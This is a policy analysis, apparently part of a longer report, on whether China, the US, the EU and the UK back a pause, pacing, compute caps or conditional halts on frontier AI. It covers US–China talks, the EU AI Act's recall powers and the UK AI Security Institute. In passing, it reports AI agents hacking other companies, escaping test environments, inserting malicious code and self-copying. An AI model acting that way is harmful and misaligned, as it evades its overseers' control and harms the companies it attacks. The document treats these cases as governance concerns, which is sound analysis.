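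China is graded "backs in part" on a conditional halt. Its rules can keep a service from the public when a safeguard is missing, and its ethics committees can end a research project. But the safeguards its regulators test most closely concern content and social order, and no official has adopted Gao's proposal to restrict systems that rewrite their own goals.

### Would China join a pause?

None of the official texts contains a promise to stop training at any level of capability. People who think China would join a pause can cite Li's and Xi's warnings, China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration and the government's long-standing support for making rules through the UN. These show that Chinese officials accept loss of control as a legitimate subject, and that Chinese diplomats could discuss it without reversing their position. But a government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and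 still decide to monitor the risk at home while its companies catch up.

The claim that China would never accept a halt usually rests on the September and December remarks. But Gao and the Global Times editors can't commit the state, and Guo was answering a question that combined a slowdown with the idea of China as a threat. In the official texts, China objects to monopolies, blocs and technology controls, all of which treat countries unequally. The texts leave open whether it would object to a halt on the same grounds or accept one that applied equally.

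Whether either government would accept a pause would depend largely on its design. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some capability scale and the best Chinese model scores 90. A pause on training anything above 100 would stop American companies at once but let Chinese companies gain another ten points. A freeze on all new training would preserve the American lead. Amodei's combination of pacing and chip restrictions would slow both countries while leaving China short of chips. Beijing would have good reason to consider the first design and refuse the other two, but Washington would probably refuse the first.

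China is graded "silent" on both a pause and a compute cap because neither Guo nor the governance texts address either. Judging by the texts, Beijing's terms would probably be equal treatment, an end to American technology controls, and a role for the UN or another body that China helped found. Washington resists the last two. In September the two governments agreed to discuss AI risk directly with each other, which avoids the dispute over international bodies but not the one over chips.

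## The US–China talks on AI risk

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2024, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The published texts of these talks include no agreement to halt or slow AI development or to cap compute. The evidence for the more ambitious promises of November 2026, on military decisions and "joint guardrails", is what Trump and his treasury secretary said afterwards.

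### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides held no second round for two years. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the Geneva meeting stalled and advises both sides to send senior officials and technical experts to talks together.

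In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them, but the White House included it in its written account of the meeting. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

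Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. Neither government's written account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). But on 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

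The two governments can agree to try to keep AI models from criminals and terrorists without restraining themselves, since each would keep its own models. According to The Wire China, American media reported a wider agenda for the summit, covering unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools, though officials had not confirmed it. Of these, unexpected behaviour is closest to the fears behind the calls for a pause.

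Specialists in both countries recommended modest aims. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the two countries to exchange technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiating an agreement or discussing export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the news agency AFP that leaving chips to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. His colleague Xiao Qian thought a dialogue couldn't end the rivalry but could manage shared risks and help prevent a crisis (Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*).

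Leaving chips out of the talks makes them easier to hold but a limit on training harder to reach, because any agreement to restrict large runs would probably have to cover who owns the chips and where they are.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a communication channel on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump lowered expectations before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claiming that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

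Each government published its own list of results. The table compares them, using the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the full Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
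| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the list |

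Apart from the names, the two texts are nearly identical, so the governments had evidently agreed on most of the wording beforehand. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his new term, but China's Foreign Ministry neither adopted it nor contradicted him. The ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

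The disagreement could leave the two countries promising to talk about different sets of incidents if the legal definition of Super Intelligence that Trump ordered in September is narrower than the Chinese understanding of AI.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. At the talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It isn't obvious that OpenAI's July incident, in which its agents broke into two other companies, would qualify. Washington could treat it as a domestic crime, while Beijing might want to know that such agents had been loose on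 the internet.

AI officials could write an agreement similar to the convention on early notification that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The convention requires states to report accidents whose radiation could matter for safety in another country, and specifies what information they must give, such as the time, place and likely cause. But even a well-defined incident channel wouldn't limit how large a model a company may train, just as the convention doesn't limit how many reactors a country may build.

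An alert also gives the other country sensitive information. If an American model escaped its test environment by a new method, a warning would help Chinese operators defend their systems, but it would also reveal what the model can do and how American safeguards had failed. Both governments therefore have a reason to delay an alert or leave out details.

Neither leader presented the September agreement as a limit on development. Xi told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

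### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed the channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

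The exchange on testing was not in the September texts. If the two governments tested models in similar ways, each would understand what the other meant by a dangerous result. They would need to understand this before they could agree to stop when a test produced one. But Bessent spoke of sharing practices, which would leave each side free to release a model that failed the other's tests. He also warned that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

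Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The new rules came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua.

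The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower but had appeared in writing. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi did put their names to a declaration with President Vladimir Putin that promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

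The missing text matters because Bessent described two different rules. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, the general's order would be enough to satisfy that rule, but a rule covering any military decision would require a person to take part in choosing the targets.

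As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Both armed forces have reasons to resist strict limits. Liao said the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and on 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

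Even the strict version would restrict only how militaries use AI, so a developer could keep training larger models without breaking it. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead.

Trump went further than Bessent. On 20 November he told reporters that the technology might be "too super", so he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a new move for him but found no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. Xinhua's account of the meeting, as relayed by Global Times,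 mentions coordination but no joint rules.

The Chinese text said another exchange under the dialogue would take place in November. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention a separate expert session, so the leaders' conversation may have been that exchange.

### What is on the table

By early December the two governments had raised the following subjects, in descending order of how firmly they had committed themselves:

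- A channel for AI incidents, and an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Both governments put these in their September texts.
- Keeping AI under human control. Xi has said this repeatedly, and Bessent listed human judgement among the subjects for the dialogue, but neither has given it a content that an outsider could check.
- Practices for testing models before release. Bessent said he expected the two sides to share them.
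- Human involvement in military decisions. Bessent reported an agreement, in two versions.
- "Joint guardrails" or "moderate regulations". Trump announced them without describing them.

This list doesn't include a halt to training, a compute cap or a slower pace of development, so the talks don't change either country's grade on those proposals. Trump's "joint guardrails" could in principle become a limit on development, but at the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

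### A first step or a substitute

If limits on AI depend on the two governments being used to talking to each other, the talks look like a first step. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between their capitals, and in August they signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. Some observers have compared the AI channel to that line, popularly remembered as a "red telephone". In September Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, but in November he promised joint guardrails. A shared approach to testing would also be useful groundwork for a conditional halt.

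The Cold War comparison also supports a more pessimistic reading. The two superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years after setting up the direct line, and the Soviet arsenal grew enormously in the meantime. The line reduced the danger of a misunderstanding while the arms race continued, which is close to what Bessent said he wanted from the AI dialogue. People who expect AI to automate its own development soon would consider a similar delay far too long.

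On that reading, the talks let both leaders show concern about AI while their companies continue as before. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. The timing of the November chip rules fits his description. Bessent also claimed on CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, a belief that would give him little reason to accept limits on American ones. His claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had hacked other companies.

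The evidence up to early December suggests that the talks are a substitute for limits. Both governments have described what they want from the dialogue, and neither has mentioned slowing down. MacCarthy and Schonander would not count that as a failure, since they think a modest exchange is more likely to survive than an attempt at something like arms control. Their advice makes sense if the main dangers are hackers and unreliable software, but it's less convincing if the danger is training ever more capable models, because sharing good practice doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

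### What a later text would have to contain

A later agreement would count as a step towards limits if it could change what a developer does with a training run. At a minimum it would need two things:

1. A trigger that both sides can recognise, such as a result on a test they both use, or a model that copies itself outside its developer's computers.
2. A consequence for development, such as stopping the run, or waiting for a fixed period before training a more capable model.

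A text that contained both would be a limit, even if a weak one. It would be stronger if it bound both countries equally and gave each a way to check the other. A longer list of reportable incidents or a written version of the military understanding would improve the channel without limiting either country.

Washington would also have trouble keeping such a promise, because no federal law lets the president order a company to stop a training run for safety reasons. The administration might have to persuade a court that the export-control law it used in June against two finished models also covers one still in training. An American commitment to halt training would therefore be much more credible if Congress passed a law giving the president that power.

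The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any limit would be more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting than from the summit's joint text. A smaller and more likely result would be a definition of an "incident", so that each government knows when it is supposed to call the other.

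## The European Union: support for pacing, with law as the main instrument

In a speech on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, sided with the chief executives who wanted to slow frontier AI. The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws and enforces some of them, including the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. She disagreed with President Trump, who had dismissed the same appeals two days earlier, and went further than the Chinese government had in its reply. But she offered only to help the companies with their own efforts and announced no limit on development. The Commission's strongest powers over these companies come from the AI Act, which governs the models they sell in Europe but doesn't let the Commission stop a training run.

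### The speech of 16 September

In her September 2026 State of the Union address, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models. To pace the frontier", according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too", and promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to a discussion. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official list of quotations and initiatives from the speech, lists the topic as how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier".

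Reuters overstated von der Leyen's position when it reported that she had "backed calls by leading U.S. AI labs for a pause", in a story Business Standard carried as *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Neither her quoted remarks on AI nor the Commission's list mentions a pause, and the companies hadn't asked for one. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training. A company could do what von der Leyen asked and still train a new model every year, as long as it slowed its work on systems that improve themselves.

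Other news organisations stayed closer to her words. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* cited a report by the German agency dpa that she wanted to help the industry shift down a gear. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) used her own verb, "pace". CNA's *EU's von der Leyen to invite frontier labs for talks* reported the invitation without describing it as support for a pause.

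Von der Leyen warned that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about models that can help build more capable versions of themselves. She described the recent cases of AI agents escaping their environments or inserting malicious code as a mere glimpse of what was to come, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen respalda ralentizar la IA de frontera* (2026).

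The two dangers call for different responses. If hostile states will soon have strong hacking tools anyway, slowing American laboratories helps Europe only if European governments and companies use the time to repair their networks. Help Net Security noted that she announced only partnerships and a meeting to address this danger. A slowdown would address the danger of self-improving models more directly, because researchers would have longer to study each generation before it helps build the next.

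The partnerships, with Canada, the United Kingdom and others, cover model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. Verification is the most directly relevant to pacing.

The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, could also help with a legal problem that Amodei raised. The EU treaties prohibit agreements between companies that limit or control technical development. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to wait 90 days between generations of models would appear to break that rule. The treaties allow exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and benefit consumers, but companies might struggle to show that a delay promotes progress. The Commission could publish guidance on which safety agreements it would tolerate, but its list of initiatives doesn't include such guidance.

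Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argued that Amodei was asking for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver when much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025. This is partly right about evaluation, which the AI Act provides for, but the Act doesn't exempt competitors who agree to slow down from antitrust law.

### The spokesman's answer two days earlier

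On 14 September, reporters asked a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Commission wanted frontier development to go faster or slower. He chose neither, replying that the EU favours innovation and welcomes AI services that fully comply with the AI Act, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis. When they asked whether companies should stop developing models that aren't safe, he referred the question to the companies and said it was up to them to prove that their services are safe for Europeans to use.

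The best case for his answer is that a regulator doesn't need a view on speed. If a company needs three more months to make a model safe, the law should make it wait three months, and if it needs only a week, the law shouldn't hold it back longer. The rule would slow only the developers that haven't solved their safety problems. This works if tests can find the problems and the danger begins only when the model reaches customers. Amodei and the employees who signed the July appeal were worried about what happens before release.

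The Jerusalem Post summed up the message in the headline *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The AI Act's testing duties don't amount to a licensing system, because developers don't have to wait for the Commission's approval before they release a general-purpose model.

Regnier also described the first signs of enforcement. According to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, a Turkish report of the same briefing, the Commission had sent its first requests for information under the Act, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to most of the newest models and was testing them.

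He said he was not aware of any contact from Anthropic about pacing. According to Politis, he added that the Commission would not enter into such bilateral talks anyway, while according to Ekonomist, he said it would not comment on them. The Commission had not yet announced a plan to discuss pacing with the companies, but its president announced one two days later. Her statement takes precedence as the EU executive's position. It is a real change, though limited to self-improving models and to the industry's own efforts.

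### Europe's own models

For most of the preceding two years, the Commission had emphasised building AI faster. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen called for a vision of where AI should take humanity and urged governments to act. Eunews (2025) expected this action to be mainly deregulation. That week the Commission proposed to withdraw its draft directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In her September 2025 address, von der Leyen called European AI "crucial for our independence", and heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported that the EU would rely on its own models.

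A year later, von der Leyen told Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented but printers across Western Europe mastered. She promised initiatives in November for using AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

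This made it easier for her to back pacing. If Europe gains mostly from using AI in hospitals and factories, it loses little when American laboratories take longer to develop their next models. But she also wanted a massive increase in European computing power and AI capabilities that Europe controls, particularly for national security.

In late November von der Leyen said that Europe must speed up in frontier models. This need not contradict her September speech, because a European company that is two years behind the leaders can work much faster without advancing the frontier. But speeding up would make an agreement harder to reach, because every new company near the frontier is another party that must agree to slow down, and Europe would be asking for restraint from its own companies as well as from others.

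The Commission gave dates for several of the September promises, including October for a climate plan and November for the industrial AI initiatives, but not for the discussion with the frontier laboratories. The EU's grade on pacing therefore reflects the invitation but not any meeting.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, though national authorities can ask it to act. Under data protection law, by contrast, Italy's regulator could act against ChatGPT on its own in 2023.

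Suppose an American company offers a model in Europe, and researchers suspect it can break into a power grid's control systems without expert help. The Commission could proceed as follows.

1. The AI Office requests the company's documents, such as its test results and its account of how it reduced the risk. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A company that gives false or misleading answers can be fined.
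2. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert that the model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission can investigate without one.
3. If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and it can appoint outside experts. It can demand access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code.
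4. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding and then close the case.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission can impose a fine, which for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

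A restriction might mean offering the model only to vetted security firms. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes the model away from existing customers, for example by switching off their access. As with China's open models, a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

These powers allow a conditional halt on sales and are stronger than anything the US federal government has written for this purpose. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

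But the Act excludes development before a model goes on sale in Europe, so these powers don't apply until then. If the same American company were training the next version of its model in Texas and planned to sell it in Europe, it might have to notify the Commission of the run. The Commission could then ask questions, but it couldn't order the company to stop. The exclusion also covers a training run in France, but the EU could pass a law to stop that run. For the one in Texas, it could only set conditions for access to its market.

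The gap is widest for the systems von der Leyen singled out. According to the Act's explanatory paragraphs, its duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if the use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. A company could keep its best model in the laboratory, use it to design the successor, and release neither in Europe. If it did release the first model there, the Commission could restrict that model, but work on the successor could continue.

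A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in August 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code. Because the commitment covers development, it is a conditional halt, which the White House accord lacks. The commitment is weak in that each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, though the Commission can read them and ask for changes.

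### Parliament and the member states

EU laws need approval from both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, so von der Leyen cannot make law by giving a speech. Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. The Act is the best evidence of how far both have been willing to go in regulating AI.

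Members of Parliament were divided over her speech, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), but their individual reactions are not a position of the Parliament.

The two institutions have since loosened the Act. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails while ignoring that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. Vranken is right about the direction of policy, but delaying the rules for recruitment software has little effect on whether the Commission can recall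 a dangerous frontier model.

Among national governments, France, Germany and Italy have the clearest record on rules for foundation models. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, they jointly proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American companies. All three governments eventually accepted binding rules. In November 2025, at a summit in Berlin, France and Germany pressed for a one-year delay to the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

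These positions predate the appeals of 2026, so they can't be treated as responses to those appeals, but they suggest that a law to slow training would have trouble passing in the Council. Such a law would normally need the votes of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have a little under half of the EU's population, so they could block it together with any fourth country.

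Ireland chairs most meetings of the Council's ministers in the second half of 2026, but the chair can't commit the other governments. The governments' leaders met in Dublin on 13 November and plan to meet on 5 February 2027 as the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction. A joint text from the leaders endorsing pacing would carry more weight than von der Leyen's speech. The grades below are based on her statements, the Commission's other statements and the AI Act, and don't assume that the leaders have endorsed her position.

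| Proposal | EU grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Backs in part | Von der Leyen supports the industry's own efforts to slow self-improving models but has proposed no limit |
| Conditional halt | Backs in part | The Commission can stop sales of a model; only a voluntary code covers its development |
| Outside evaluation | Backs | The Commission can compel a company to open its model to evaluators |
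| Pause | Silent | The Commission's statements on the 2026 appeals do not address one |
| Compute cap | Silent | The AI Act has a threshold, and the Commission has not commented on a cap |

### Little to pause, and a market to close

Sceptical members of Parliament pointed out that most of the world's leading AI developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews. A European slowdown would hardly delay the appearance of a dangerous model. Europe also gives up little by supporting pacing, since nearly all of the burden would fall on American and Chinese companies. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute also criticised the speech, telling Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

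Defenders of the European approach can answer that the EU doesn't need its own laboratories to influence those elsewhere. Companies want to sell in its large economy of about 450 million people. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If the Commission demanded better protection against misuse, the developer would probably build it into the model that Americans use too. Von der Leyen called the AI Act a crucial part of putting guardrails in place and said it put Europe in a position to shape global efforts.

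A company can also keep its models out of the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A company that expected large profits from automated research might decide to delay serving European customers. If the Commission forced a strong model off the market, European firms would lose access to it while their American competitors kept it. They might also be less able to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Regnier acknowledged in June that the newest models bring significant benefits for cyber defence.

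He was responding that month to the American order that made Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models for foreigners, including users in allied countries. According to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*, the Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the episode another illustration of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty. Europe can close its market to an American model, but Washington can cut off the supply first, so the Commission has the most bargaining power when the company wants to sell and the American government allows it.

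Europe also needs experts who can judge the models it proposes to admit or exclude. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that frontier skills, including evaluation, build up over time, and that Europe needs enough technical depth even if it doesn't win the race to build larger models. This is a better argument for European models than independence alone, because people who have built a frontier model are more likely to notice when another company's test results look wrong.

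Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but said that the EU still lacked clear red lines and "a credible answer" for systems that can't be shown to stay under human control. The EU could supply one by making access to its market depend on how a company develops its models. For example, it could bar a model if its developer had used it to build a successor without first completing an agreed set of safety tests. That would apply European law to how laboratories in California work, so the US government would almost certainly object. The Commission would also need inspectors or company records to check that the tests had taken place. The plan would require a new law, which the Council would have to approve, and the Council has just postponed parts of the existing one.

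## The United Kingdom: testing and preparation in place of a halt

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier models. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot make a company open a model to evaluators or stop a model itself. In September 2026 the government rejected a proposed power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. In late November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" in AI, but he did not ask developers to slow down.

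### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to publish its plan for staying below that point, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below it. The plans were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

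The commitments are the closest Britain has come to sponsoring a conditional halt, and they cover development as well as release. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If a model reaches that threshold halfway through training and the company can't find a safeguard that works, the company has promised to stop developing it.

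But the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards work. A company that sets a very high threshold might never reach it, and no government can enforce the promise. The commitments still improve on the G7's 2023 code, because outsiders can more easily notice a broken promise when the company has published its threshold in advance.

### The promised bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a law could have made the Seoul promises enforceable. The new government said that month that it would seek to legislate, but it had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026.

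Ministers' answers in Parliament show how the policy changed. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record. Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Lloyd gave the same answer in October when asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions.

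Under this approach, the financial regulator would deal with software that approves loans, and the medicines regulator with software that reads scans. This makes sense for harm caused by a particular product, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose model in training, which has no users yet. Clark and Lloyd both said the approach would apply to "most" systems, which left room for separate rules on frontier models, but neither promised any.

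Ministers gave similar answers when MPs raised the gravest risks. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said the government would ensure that companies "are able to make their own products safe", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). In May 2026 he listed three policies for responsible development: expertise inside government, a British industry that checks AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. An MP then raised warnings of existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. None of Narayan's three policies limits what a developer may build, so they fall far short of the moratorium that the 2025 superintelligence statement called for.

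On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's main AI announcements in October and November included neither. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

### Refusing the Paris declaration

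About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 that called for open, inclusive and safe AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign. The trade article *UK AI Security Institute tackles AI* attributes their refusal to concerns about national security and global governance.

The two governments objected to different things. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. Some critics suspected that Britain was trying to please Washington, but Downing Street denied this.

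The declaration did not propose a halt, so neither Britain's refusal to sign it nor China's signature shows what either government thinks of one. Britain's refusal does fit its government's growing emphasis on security. Three days after the summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were studying dangers such as AI's potential to help people develop chemical and biological weapons, and were not looking into free speech or deciding what counts as bias.

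### What the AI Security Institute can do

The government set up the institute in 2023 to give policymakers evidence about advanced AI and technical tools for governing it, according to its founding overview, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Developers let its scientists test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. The institute employs more than a hundred technical experts. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

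If testers found a week before a release that a model's safeguards were easy to bypass, they could tell the company and warn ministers. The company could fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

The institute also can't require companies to give it access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had made its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted American organisations. Washington had asked companies to withhold their models from the institute, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House reversed this in October after Narayan lobbied for access. The institute then resumed testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

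A legal right to test might not have helped, because Anthropic could have kept the model out of Britain and the US government could have stopped the company from sharing it at all. The best argument for keeping the institute separate from any regulator is that companies may be more open with scientists who can't punish them. But this arrangement gives Britain no fallback when a company or the White House refuses access.

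Narayan (2026) made the case for building expertise first in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. He is right that a law needs people who can apply it, but the inspectors of 1833 also had a law to enforce, which limited children's working hours, and they could enter mills without the owners' consent. The institute has far more experts than the first inspectorate had, but it has no comparable law to enforce.

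### The emergency shutdown power

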